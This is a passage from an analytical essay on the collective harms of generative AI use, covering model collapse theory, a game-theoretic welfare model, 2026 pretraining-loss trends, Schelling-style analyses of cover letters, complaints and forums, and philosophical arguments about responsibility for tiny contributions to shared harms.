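Developers keep the human-written web when they train a new model, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the original data with adding to it. Models tended toward collapse when each generation's output replaced the original data. They did not when the output was added to the original data and all earlier output, and this held for models of different sizes and designs.

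Simple statistics show why. Suppose a "model" only has to learn one number, such as an average, from a batch of human data, and its expected squared error is 1. It then generates a new batch of the same size, and the next model learns from that. If the new batch replaces the old one, each generation inherits the previous error and adds another of the same size, so the error after ten generations is 10. If the new batch joins the old ones, it makes up only half the data in the second generation and a third in the next, so its random noise matters less each time:

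error after *G* generations = 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*G*²

The error is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a broad range of statistical models.

A bounded error can still be a loss, however. If people had written all ten batches, the error would be 0.1. The nine AI batches contain no new information, and a developer who could recognize them could reduce the error to 1 by discarding them. Much of the dispute among theorists comes from their use of different baselines. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data, and finds that the first does worse unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* replies that this condition is enough to prevent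 collapse but isn't necessary.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others can still collapse severely. But these analyses mostly assume that raw output goes straight into training. People usually choose, correct or test a chatbot's output before publishing it, and a program that someone has debugged may contain information that the model didn't have.

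### The collaboration game

None of this work covers how people respond when AI gets worse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models that feedback as a "collaboration game". People work in pairs on a product, such as a report, and share its benefit equally. Each person can do their part themselves, have AI do it, or do nothing.

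In the main example, a person's own work is worth 4.5 to the pair for each contributor, so each partner receives half of that, 2.25, from each person who works. Working costs 2 in effort, and using AI costs 1.5. The quality of AI work starts at the human level and falls as more people use it:

value of AI work = 4.5 − *m* × *x*

Here *x* is the share of people who use AI, and *m* is how much quality AI would lose if everyone used it. What the partner contributes doesn't depend on one's own choice, so each person needs to compare only three numbers:

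- working oneself brings 4.5/2 − 2 = 0.25;
- doing nothing brings 0;
- using AI brings (4.5 − *m* × *x*)/2 − 1.5, which is 0.75 − *m* × *x*/2.

Without AI, everyone works, because 0.25 is better than nothing, and each person ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.

If collapse is strong, with *m* = 2, a person who uses AI gets 0.75 − *x*. The first person to use it gets 0.75 instead of 0.25, so others follow until half the population uses AI and both choices bring 0.25. At that point AI work is worth only 3.5. Half the people contribute 4.5 at a cost of 2 and half contribute 3.5 at a cost of 1.5, so the average payoff is (2.5 + 2)/2 = 2.25. Everyone is worse off than before AI, but nobody gains by returning to unaided work.

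If collapse is weak (*m* = 0.4), using AI still brings 0.55 when everyone does it, so everyone uses it. AI's work is then worth 4.1, and the average payoff is 4.1 − 1.5 = 2.6.

Baumann and colleagues also consider tasks that nobody would do without AI, because half the benefit is less than the cost of the effort. Transcripts of meetings are one of their examples. If the benefit is 3.5 and the costs are unchanged, AI helps even when collapse is strong:

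| Task | Average payoff without AI | With AI, weak collapse | With AI, strong collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would do it anyway (benefit 4.5) | 2.5 | 2.6; everyone uses AI | 2.25; half use AI, half work themselves |
| Nobody would do it unaided (benefit 3.5) | 0 | 1.6; everyone uses AI | 0.375; a quarter use AI, the rest do nothing |

### When human and AI work coexist

The 2.25 is an instance of a theorem. Whenever human and AI work coexist stably in a task that people would have done anyway, average welfare is lower than it was without AI. The proof is short. People choose both only if the effort that AI saves equals their own half of the loss in quality. The whole loss in quality is therefore twice the saving. In the example, a person who uses AI saves 0.5 in effort but contributes 1 less, and the partner bears half of that. The total loss is

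share of people using AI × (cost of human work − cost of using AI) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This result depends on people sharing the benefit with a partner, but not on quality declining in a straight line. If people worked alone and kept the whole benefit, they would switch to AI only until its work, minus the cost, was worth 2.5, the same as their own. A quarter of them would use AI, and everyone would still get 2.5. Collapse would cancel the gain from AI but leave no one worse off. Baumann and colleagues defend the shared benefit by arguing that even one employee's presentation mostly benefits the people who see it. That is reasonable for journalism or research but less so for private notes.

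In this model, more severe collapse can leave people better off, because AI that deteriorates quickly drives its users away. The worst case in the example is *m* = 1, where everyone uses AI and the average payoff is 2.0. With *m* = 4, only a quarter of people use AI and the average payoff is 2.375. Limited AI use can still be better than a ban. With *m* = 2, the average payoff is 2.5 + 0.5*x* − 2*x*², which peaks at about 2.53 when one person in eight uses AI, although half of people use it when left to choose for themselves.

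Baumann and colleagues go further and treat a stable mixture of human and AI work as a sign of harm. This follows only if people are alike. Suppose AI work is always worth 4.3, so its quality never collapses. People who need 2 units of effort to do the work themselves will use AI, since they save 0.5 and lose only 0.1, their half of the drop in quality. People who need only 1.55 units will keep doing it themselves. The mixture is stable, and each person who switched has added 0.3 to total welfare. If some reporters at a newspaper draft with AI and others don't, the mixture may reflect either harm or a gain like this one.

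In an extension of the model, people who use AI for routine tasks also use it, out of habit, for creative ones. With the paper's figures, the average loss from AI is 0.12 when people do only creative work and 0.75 when routine tasks take up about 56 percent of their time. This calculation assumes the extreme case where people must use the same method for both kinds of task. In the version without AI, they do the routine work by hand out of habit, which makes the comparison less favorable to AI. If people can choose a method for each task, the loss shrinks steadily as routine work increases and eventually becomes a gain.

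### How fast AI improved in 2026

Baumann and colleagues write in their abstract that AI will "assuredly and profoundly reduce collective welfare" unless someone intervenes. That conclusion depends on the value of *m*, which they assume and do not estimate. In their main example, AI becomes harmful once *m* exceeds 0.5, meaning that universal use would cut the quality of AI work by more than 11 percent.

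The first place to look for any serious damage from reusing AI text is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The standard measure of pretraining is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

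OpenAI's pretraining loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to *Perplexity and Intelligence* by the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. So the models became much better at prediction just as AI-written text was spreading across the web.

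OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though its author doubts this. One reason for concern is that newer models train on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested the base versions of 19 downloadable models on code, web pages and other material that appeared after the models' training data ended. Results for the three kinds of text agreed closely, so the focus on code probably matters little.

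Neither test rules out every form of collapse. AI probably wrote some of the recent web pages used as test material, and may have written some of OpenAI's code. A model trained on AI text would predict such material more easily, so a falling loss could partly reflect writing becoming more uniform.

The timing is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped suddenly. The flat stretch might look like the effect of worse data, but gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. That would explain both the flat stretch and the drop without any change in the quality of the web.

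Chatbots could keep improving for some time even if the text they are trained on were getting worse, so one can't judge that text by the quality of the chatbots. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

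### Better AI can still leave people worse off

Progress does not by itself refute the collaboration game, because collapse and progress can happen together. Suppose that research raises the value of AI work by a fixed amount, whatever the number of users, while *m* stays at 2 and human work is still worth 4.5:

| Improvement from research | Share using AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
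| 0.5 | 75% | 2.125 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.0 |

At first, better AI lowers welfare because it attracts more users, whose numbers bring its quality back down to the same 3.5. Further progress raises welfare only once everyone uses AI, and in this example the improvement has to exceed 1.5, a third of the value of human work, before people are better off than without AI. Progress at the 2026 pace might pass such a threshold quickly. The table also assumes that collapse is strong, but developers have some control over how strong it is.

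### Developers choose their data

Unlike most contributors to a diffuse harm, AI companies suffer from it directly. A company that trains on bad text gets a bad model, and it can test a dataset on small models before training a large one.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much the choice of training text matters. They trained small models on different combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given score on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better recipes. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, developers started from scrapes of the whole internet and trained a program to predict which pages would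 make a model better.

Such filters can drop a dull AI-written article for the same reason they drop a dull human one, without identifying who wrote it. But they can't restore what nobody wrote, such as the answers programmers no longer post on public forums. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can expand a collection without hurting the model. They warn that pretraining progress could stall if it can't, since a fixed stock of data can be refined only so far. A large model also needs so much text that strict filtering would force it to reread the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

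### What would show a real decline

A convincing experiment would keep the model's design, computing budget and amount of text fixed, and change only the source of the text. An experimenter could adapt Patel and Han's method and train identical models on three collections: web pages from before ChatGPT, recent pages, and recent pages with as much AI-written text as possible removed. The tests would have to use material that people are known to have written, on subjects that all three collections could cover.

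If the model trained on recent pages did worst and removing the AI text closed the gap, reuse of AI text would be the cause. If the gap remained, the more likely cause would be that people are writing less, or less well, in public. If all three models did equally well, the damage from reuse would be too small to matter, at least at that size of model. The tests should include rare subjects and small languages, since the average score on common topics could stay the same while the model lost its knowledge of them.

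*Strong Model Collapse* predicts from theory that larger models are harmed more when synthetic text differs significantly from real text. Patel and Han's practical guess is that larger models can train on a good deal of poor text without harm. If only large models declined, no experiment that a university could afford would detect it.

Even a clear result would give only part of *m*. The collaboration game is about the quality of the finished work, after reinforcement learning and everything else a developer does to make up for poor text. A company might keep its chatbot as good as ever by spending more on filters, licensed archives and paid writers. The harm from reuse would then be a higher training cost, which users would pay through higher prices without noticing any decline in the answers.

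## What the cases share and how well they are measured

In each of the seven cases, people save effort with AI and use up something they share with others. Applicants and students use up signal value, because employers learn less from a good letter or grade once a chatbot can produce it. People who send complaints, lawsuits, bug reports and scientific papers use up shared capacity, meaning the limited hours of those who have to read them. Writers who take ideas from the same model reduce variety. Programmers who stop posting in public, and bloggers who fill the web with AI-written pages, run down a shared stock of text that people and language models learn from.

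Some cases belong to more than one type. Recruiters who receive hundreds of letters per hire lack capacity as well as information. As admissions essays become more alike, they also become less useful to colleges, which read them to tell applicants apart. Scientific papers take up reviewers' time, complex prose is no longer a sign of a stronger paper, and invented references damage the shared literature. A forum post is both a public answer and training text. A rule that repairs one kind of loss may therefore leave another untouched. For example, a cap on submissions saves moderators' time but doesn't make the papers easier to judge.

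### Schelling's two lines

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how such choices differ in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). The paper begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets. One of them called this foolish but did it too because the others did.

In Schelling's diagrams, everyone has the same two options, such as using AI or holding back, and the payoff from each option depends only on how many others hold back. Each option has a line showing how its payoff changes as more people hold back. In a social dilemma, using AI always has the higher payoff, but both payoffs rise as more people hold back, and everyone is better off if all hold back than if nobody does. The number *k* is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back even if nobody else does.

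In an invented example, an office receives 80 complaints a day and can handle either 100 short ones or 85 long ones. Chatbots make long complaints easy to write, and each sender would accept 30 more minutes of waiting for the advantage of a long one. By the queueing formula used for complaints, everyone waits 24 minutes if all complaints are short and 96 minutes if all are long. If one person switches back to a short complaint, the wait falls by only 3 minutes, and that person loses an advantage for which they would have waited 30. If 14 people switch, the wait falls to just under 66 minutes and each of them comes out slightly ahead, so *k* is 14. The other 66 people gain more, because they wait less and still send long complaints.

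Cover letters work differently. In the earlier example with one kind of post, a less able applicant gets 60 without a letter, no matter how many others also go without, and at least 79 with one. No group of less able applicants gains by giving up letters, because only the able applicants benefit when they do. Schelling found a similar pattern in the use of common land. People who stay off the land help only those who still use it, so they would need compensation to come out ahead.

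The harm also builds up at different speeds:

| Share using a chatbot (of less able applicants, or of people who complain) | What the average letter-writer is worth | Average time in the office |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 24 minutes |
| 25% | 92 | 30 minutes |
| 50% | 87 | 40 minutes |
| 75% | 83 | 58 minutes |
| All | 80 | 96 minutes |

Job application letters lose the most value when the first quarter of applicants start using AI, while an office that handles requests suffers most from the last quarter of users. By the time employers notice that letters have changed, most of their value may be gone, and a few people holding back would restore little of it. An office near its limit can deteriorate suddenly, but a small fall in requests then helps a great deal. The evidence is consistent with both patterns but doesn't prove either. Employers on Freelancer.com gave letters less weight within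 a month, when the site's tool was writing about a sixth of them, whereas federal courts have taken in many more lawsuits without measurable delay.

A few writers who don't use a chatbot can add a lot of variety. If 100 writers all take the same plot from a chatbot, readers have one plot to choose from, but if five of them each think of a different one, readers have six. Whether any writers do so depends on the reward. In Schelling's cases where a mixture of choices is best, the mixture arises without intervention if people prefer to be in the minority. Editors who paid more for unusual stories would create that preference. Doshi and Hauser's evaluators rated each story separately, so they gave writers no such reward.

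### Thresholds and lines that cross

A forum can need a minimum number of users to survive, because it is worth little to a programmer unless many others use it. Suppose that 100 programmers each choose between a forum and a chatbot. The forum is worth 10 to each of them if everyone uses it, and proportionally less if fewer do. The chatbot learns from the forum's posts, so it is worth 8 if everyone posts and 4 if nobody does. With 67 or more people on the forum, each does better there and stays without a rule. With fewer, each does better with the chatbot, so the forum empties and everyone ends up with 4 instead of 10. If 50 people stayed on the forum anyway, each would get 5, but any of them could get about 6 by switching to the chatbot.

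Suppose the chatbot improves by 2 points at every level of forum use. The threshold rises to 100, so a single departure is enough to empty the forum, and everyone ends up with 6. The improvement leaves them all without a forum they would have preferred to keep. If the chatbot were worth more than 10 without any forum, closing the forum would harm no one.

New questions on Stack Overflow fell by 41 percent in 2023, 49 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025. One would expect the decline to accelerate below a threshold, but chatbots also improved each year, which could produce the same pattern.

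In the collaboration game, used earlier for training text, the two lines cross. With strong collapse, they cross where half the people use AI, and both choices have the same payoff there. If a group goes back to unaided work, AI improves, and some people who were working unaided switch to it until half the population uses it again. Schelling noted that such defections can cancel the effect of a group's restraint.

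Past a threshold, a harm may persist even after its cause is removed. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems on a scale from 0 to 1. Exploration, such as diagnosing a fault or testing alternatives, maintains this ability, and AI that simply supplies answers reduces exploration. With the paper's example figures, the ability settles at 0.95 when people explore 85 percent as much as they could, and at 0.79 when they explore 60 percent as much. Below 50 percent, it shrinks toward zero. If it has fallen below 0.05 by the time people give up AI, it keeps shrinking, and only deliberate retraining can restore it.

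Battu has no data on whether real skills behave this way. The threshold comes from assuming that skill is disproportionately hard to rebuild once people have little left, and under a different assumption skills recover smoothly. AI that prompts people to explore more, for example by offering competing hypotheses, raises the ability instead of lowering it.

### When gaming hides quality

In Spence's theory, people differ in one hidden quality, and a signal can sort them perfectly. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ in both their natural action and their gaming ability. The natural action is what a person would do if nobody were judging, such as how carefully an applicant would read a job post. Gaming ability is how easily the person can improve on that when someone is judging. An employer who sees a strong cover letter cannot tell which of the two produced it.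 As gaming becomes easier or the stakes rise, the letter reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), uses a simple version:

observed action = natural action + *m* × β × gaming ability

Here *m* is how easy the action is to game, and β is the weight the observer gives it. Suppose natural action and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and the observer keeps adjusting β until it fits the data. With *m* = 1, natural differences account for about 68 percent of the variation in what the observer sees. If a chatbot raises *m* to 3, that share falls to 40 percent, even though the observer now gives the action less weight and so offers less reason to game it. In this model, information is lost only because some people game more than others, so a tool that improved every letter by the same amount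 would do no damage.

Frankel and Kartik also identify an externality between observers. When more people use a signal, the stakes rise, and the signal can become less informative for those who already relied on it. If employers who distrust letters turn to transcripts, students gain more from each extra A, and grades may become less informative to graduate schools. In this way, one diffuse harm could contribute to another.

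Gaming a signal does not always make it less informative. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar students in Brazil who took the same test either to assess their schools or to compete for places at top universities. When admission was at stake, the gap between richer and poorer students widened, probably because richer students prepared more. Yet the scores became more informative about how students later did in college. Preparing for an exam may teach something useful, while pasting in a chatbot's letter seldom does. But if a job consists largely of directing AI, an employer may want the skill that the letter now shows.

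### The evidence side by side

The figures below have different units, so the cases cannot be ranked by size.

| Case | Best estimate | Design | Main rival explanation | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | Link between tailoring and callbacks 52 percent weaker (Cui and colleagues) | One market before and after a tool's launch | Other changes in the market in the same months | Less able applicants |
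| Grades | About 3 points more A's in an average course (Chirikov) | Courses with more and less writing or coding, over time | Students learned more | Students whose grades rise |
| Complaints and lawsuits | Federal civil cases without a lawyer up from about 11 to 16.8 percent (Shah and Levy) | Trend before and after ChatGPT | Changes in legal aid or attitudes to suing | People who could not afford a lawyer |
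| Papers | 36 to 60 percent more preprints per author who adopts AI (Kusumegi and colleagues) | Adopters compared with similar authors | Authors adopt AI in productive periods | Authors who find English hard |
| Writing | Stories 0.87 points more alike, where unaided stories spanned 8.1 (Doshi and Hauser) | Randomized experiment | All the ideas came from one prompt | Less creative writers |
| Public answers | 15 percent fewer posts over six months (del Rio-Chanona and colleagues) | One site compared with four others | Something else that affected only Stack Overflow | Programmers who get instant answers |
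| Training text | None for models in use; collapse in the laboratory | Models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output | Developers filter their data and keep human text | People who publish with less effort |

Only the writing study assigned AI at random, and it was an online experiment with stories that nobody was trying to sell. The estimates for lawsuits, papers and public answers measure changes in what people do, such as filing more lawsuits or posting fewer answers. They show how much pressure AI puts on a shared resource but not how much damage follows.

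### Why a trial can find a benefit and miss the harm

A randomized trial usually gives AI to some people, withholds it from others and compares the two groups. In Schelling's diagram, this measures the gap between the two lines at a single point. If 40 of the 80 people in the office example use a chatbot, everyone waits 40 minutes, but the users also gain an advantage from their long complaints, which the trial measures as a benefit worth 30 minutes each. If everyone used a chatbot, each person would wait 72 minutes longer than if nobody did, and would be 42 minutes worse off even after counting that benefit. The trial misses this harm because both groups wait longer, so the added wait cancels out when researchers compare them.

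The harm can also fall mainly on the comparison group, which makes the benefit look larger. Suppose 2,000 applicants compete for 200 jobs, and the half with AI get 104 and the other half get 96. The trial finds that AI raises the chance of getting a job by 8 percent, but if everyone had AI, each half would get 100 jobs.

The usual analysis assumes no interference, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. According to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026), Michael Sobel showed in 2006 that when this assumption fails, the difference between the treated and untreated groups mixes the direct effect with the spillover, even if researchers assigned people at random.

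A good example is the grammar-software experiment that Cui and colleagues cite, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023). In 2021, the researchers offered the software to half of 480,948 people joining an online labor market, and those offered it were 8 percent more likely to be hired. The researchers say they cannot tell whether these people took jobs from others. They expect any such displacement to be small because newcomers compete with established workers, but the experiment did not include the established workers who might have lost out.

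Another common problem is that people in the comparison group may see colleagues using an AI tool and start using it themselves, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns. This shrinks the measured effect, whereas harm that passes to the comparison group inflates the measured benefit.

The debate about social media faces the same difficulty. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) points out that in most trials, researchers ask individual users, typically adults, to quit or cut back for a few weeks while most of their friends carry on. A small effect in such a trial is weak evidence of what happened when a whole generation of teenagers joined. Felton lists several ways heavy use can affect people who abstain, including changes in how institutions work. Employers' lower trust in letters is a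 change of that kind, and it affects applicants who have never used a chatbot.

### Designs that can detect the harm

To study widespread access to generative AI, Felton suggests assigning it to whole groups instead of individuals. In a two-stage design, researchers also vary the share of people in each group who get it. For example, a university could give a chatbot to 10 percent of the students in some courses and 90 percent in others. Comparing the students without the chatbot in the two kinds of course would show how much other students' use affects them.

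This works only if the harm stays inside the group. A complaints office is a natural group, because its backlog mostly affects the people who write to it. Transcripts go to employers everywhere, so if grades in one course become less informative, employers also read grades from other courses differently. Stack Overflow and, for training purposes, the public web are each a single shared resource, so harm to them isn't confined to one group.

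A staggered rollout, in which a tool reaches some places before others, can let researchers study a much larger area. Google's AI summaries reached American readers before many Europeans, which allowed Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan to compare different language editions of Wikipedia. This method works only if the tool doesn't affect the places that are still waiting for it. If the summaries had also discouraged the volunteers who write the German and French editions, the comparison would have missed that effect.

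A comparison within one market can miss effects on the market as a whole. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the Bid Writer raised callbacks by 5.2 percent, assuming that the tool's market-wide effects were about the same for workers with and without access. If so, those effects cancel out of the estimate. They became visible only when the economists compared all bids before and after the launch. Among letters written without the tool, the link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 78 percent. This second comparison covers the whole market, so there is no unaffected market to compare it with.

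A structural model, such as Galdin and Silbert's, can simulate the missing comparison. But if the model describes employers or workers wrongly, the simulated market is wrong too, and there is no real market to check it against.

### From a weaker signal to a loss of welfare

Evidence that letters are less closely linked to callbacks, or that stories are more similar, does not show that employers make worse hires or that readers are bored. It can even be unclear whether the effect is harmful or beneficial. If good writing signals ability, help with writing hides information about ability, but van Inwegen and colleagues suggest that good writing may just make the facts about an applicant easier to understand. That would explain why employers rated the workers they hired about the same with the grammar software (8.84 out of 10) as without it (8.835).

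Galdin and Silbert provide the only estimate of lost welfare from a real market among the table's seven cases, a 1 percent fall in total surplus. The estimate already counts the time workers save on letters, which took them about 44 minutes in total per job before ChatGPT. The loss also depends on the fact that abler workers in this market tend to need higher pay. If they had been the cheapest, competition on price would have selected them and losing the letters would have done little harm. The simulation behind the estimate leaves out AI's effect on the work itself. If programmers with AI finish jobs much faster, that gain could easily exceed 1 percent.

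None of these studies measures the time institutions spend preventing harm. An employer who replaces letters with interviews may hire people who are just as good, so a study would find no change in hiring, even though staff spent hours interviewing. Instructors at Princeton now also spend time supervising exams.

A lack of visible damage is also weak evidence where harm might build up unseen. Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models people who judge the risk of relying on AI by how often they have seen it fail. Each period without failures leads them to rely on it more, which reduces their ability to work without it, so the true risk rises while the perceived risk falls. The model is preliminary and contains no data, but it implies that people's current output is a poor test of whether they are losing ability. Battu proposes testing people without AI on unfamiliar problems, which would show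 any loss.

Even with perfect measurements, researchers would still have to choose how to add them up. Schelling remarked that a simple total can be of little interest when the same event matters very differently to different people. If a chatbot helps one tenant get a dangerous boiler repaired and makes forty others wait an extra day for an answer about parking, the total days lost do not show whether tenants are better off.

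## Responsibility when each contribution is tiny

An applicant who uses a chatbot for one cover letter makes other people's letters less valuable, but by too little for anyone to notice. In the earlier example with one kind of post, suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half of them able, and 250 of the less able already send good letters. The average letter-writer is then worth 86.67 to an employer. If one more less able applicant sends a letter, the average drops to 86.63. Each of the 750 people who had already sent one loses about 0.04, or 26.6 in total, and the newcomer gains 25.6. In this model, an able applicant who uses the chatbot does not harm the others, because employers are right to think that person able.

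Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to add such a tiny share to a large harm, and if so, why.

### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns the machine's switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but together they cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

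Parfit thought each torturer was acting just as wrongly as before and offered two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to feel, so each torturer causes a lot of suffering in total, spread over a thousand people. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

Parfit preferred to appeal to the set of acts because of a variation on the case in which only one torturer comes to work and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses the button once. This has the same effect as one press did when all the torturers worked, but now nobody else is adding to the pain. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed, and they can accept the appeal to a set of acts without changing their minds.

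He limited the principle in two ways that matter for cover letters. First, people act wrongly as part of a set only if they know the facts and believe that enough others will do the same. Second, the group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders. In the letter model, this also excludes able applicants who use a chatbot, because the harm comes from the less able users.

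A less able applicant who understands all this might still have a defense. The torturers' acts benefit nobody, whereas the applicant gains 25.6 and others lose 26.6. That is mostly a transfer, and in Galdin and Silbert's market it would tend to go to people who need the money more. If there were two kinds of job and a bad match wasted work, the sender of the same letter would gain about 12 and the others would lose about 53. That case is closer to Parfit's example of commuters who drive to save time and delay a thousand others by two seconds each.

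The applicant also competes with people who use chatbots. If everyone else sends a good letter, the only one who refuses to use a chatbot gets 60 instead of 79. Parfit noted that trustworthy people could escape such a dilemma by each promising to hold back if all the others do, but that large groups rarely reach unanimity. If employers have stopped reading letters, one person's restraint helps nobody. Parfit similarly argued that when donors pour water into a cart for thirsty men in a desert, someone who arrives when the cart is full has no reason to add another pint.

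### Taking part without making a difference

Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act that makes no difference should count as part of the harmful set. One of a thousand torturers could reply that the other 999 did the harm. The philosopher Christopher Kutz answers this for some cases by arguing that people share in a result when they intend to do their part in a joint project. If two friends go on a picnic and one lays the blanket on a flower bed, the other owes the gardener something too. But applicants who use chatbots, like drivers in a traffic jam, have no joint project.

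In a later proposal, the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren no longer require the intention. They think it is enough that a person adds to whatever causes the harm, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, when enough others add to it too. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, objects that the proposal covers groups that could exist but don't. It would give her a moral reason not to walk down a quiet street, because a crowd would form if everyone in the city did the same. This is easy to fix by counting only groups that may really form. Her deeper objection is that adding to a cause gives someone a moral reason only if the addition might help bring about the result.

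Nefsky thinks an act can help cause a harm without being decisive. An AI-written cover letter may help convince a recruiter that letters have become meaningless, even if the recruiter would have reached that conclusion without it. If this is right, a letter matters most while employers are still forming their opinion, which took about a month on Freelancer.com.

### A small chance of a large harm

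Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that no special principle about groups is necessary. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. Most customers don't affect the order. But a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of being among a number of buyers that is an exact multiple of 25, and in that case the purchase causes 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering. If *n* people act, with a total benefit of *g* and a total harm of *B*, then

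expected net benefit of one act = *g*/*n* − *B*/*n*

The expected net effect of one purchase is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit. Kagan accepts an exception if a customer somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day. One more purchase would then do no harm, and he would not condemn it.

A similar calculation works for cover letters. Suppose an employer will stop reading them once 500 AI-written ones arrive in a season, and that this would do applicants 20,000 units of harm in total. If an applicant thinks every total from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their letter brings the total to 500. The expected harm is 20 units, so the applicant should write the letter unaided unless the chatbot's benefit is more than 20 units.

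Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that people usually know too much for this calculation to apply. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. Each purchase leads to almost no extra shirts on average, because sales are very unlikely to reach exactly 18,001, although dividing the 5,000 extra shirts among 5,000 buyers suggests one shirt per purchase. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers, such as meat that shops fail to sell, and that even small buffers, if reliable, make an individual's chance of making a difference tiny.

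*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, reports that Nefsky uses the same point to question appeals to expected value. An earlier post on the same blog, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), defends such appeals, arguing that either many contributions each make a small difference or a few trigger a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases. That is a good reply to someone who knows only the average effect, but it doesn't help with the T-shirts, because the buyer knows that sales are far from the threshold.

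The same applicant could therefore be blameless or not, depending on what they know. An applicant who is sure that the total will be above 800 has no chance of making the difference at 500. Many applicants are probably in this position if AI writing is as common in cover letters as Isley and colleagues found it to be in admissions essays. But knowledge can also increase the expected harm. An applicant who thinks the total will fall between 451 and 550 has a 1 in 100 chance of making the difference, so the expected harm is 200.

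The letter model has no threshold, but there too the early users do the most damage. The first less able applicant to send a letter causes the others a combined loss of about 40, and the last causes a loss of 20. But in early 2023, the first users could hardly have known what their letters would do to other people's. Now that the effect is well known, each additional letter probably does less harm.

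Budolfson's buffers don't absorb the harm to direct rivals. In the earlier example of 2,000 people competing for 200 jobs, someone who starts using AI raises their chance of a job by about 0.8 percentage points, and the other applicants' combined chances fall by the same amount because there are still only 200 jobs. It's hard to call that wrong in itself. An applicant who spends an extra evening on a letter does the same to rivals, and someone who starts using AI when rivals already use it is partly recovering what those rivals gained.

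Kagan also denies that a case like the harmless torturers is possible. Before the first switch is turned on, the victim would report no pain. If no single turn ever made a noticeable difference, the victim would still report no pain after the thousandth turn, when they are in agony. At least one turn must therefore be noticeable, and each torturer risks making it. This resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but it is disputed whether there must be an exact grain whose removal does. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion was wrong.

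### Responsibility without blame

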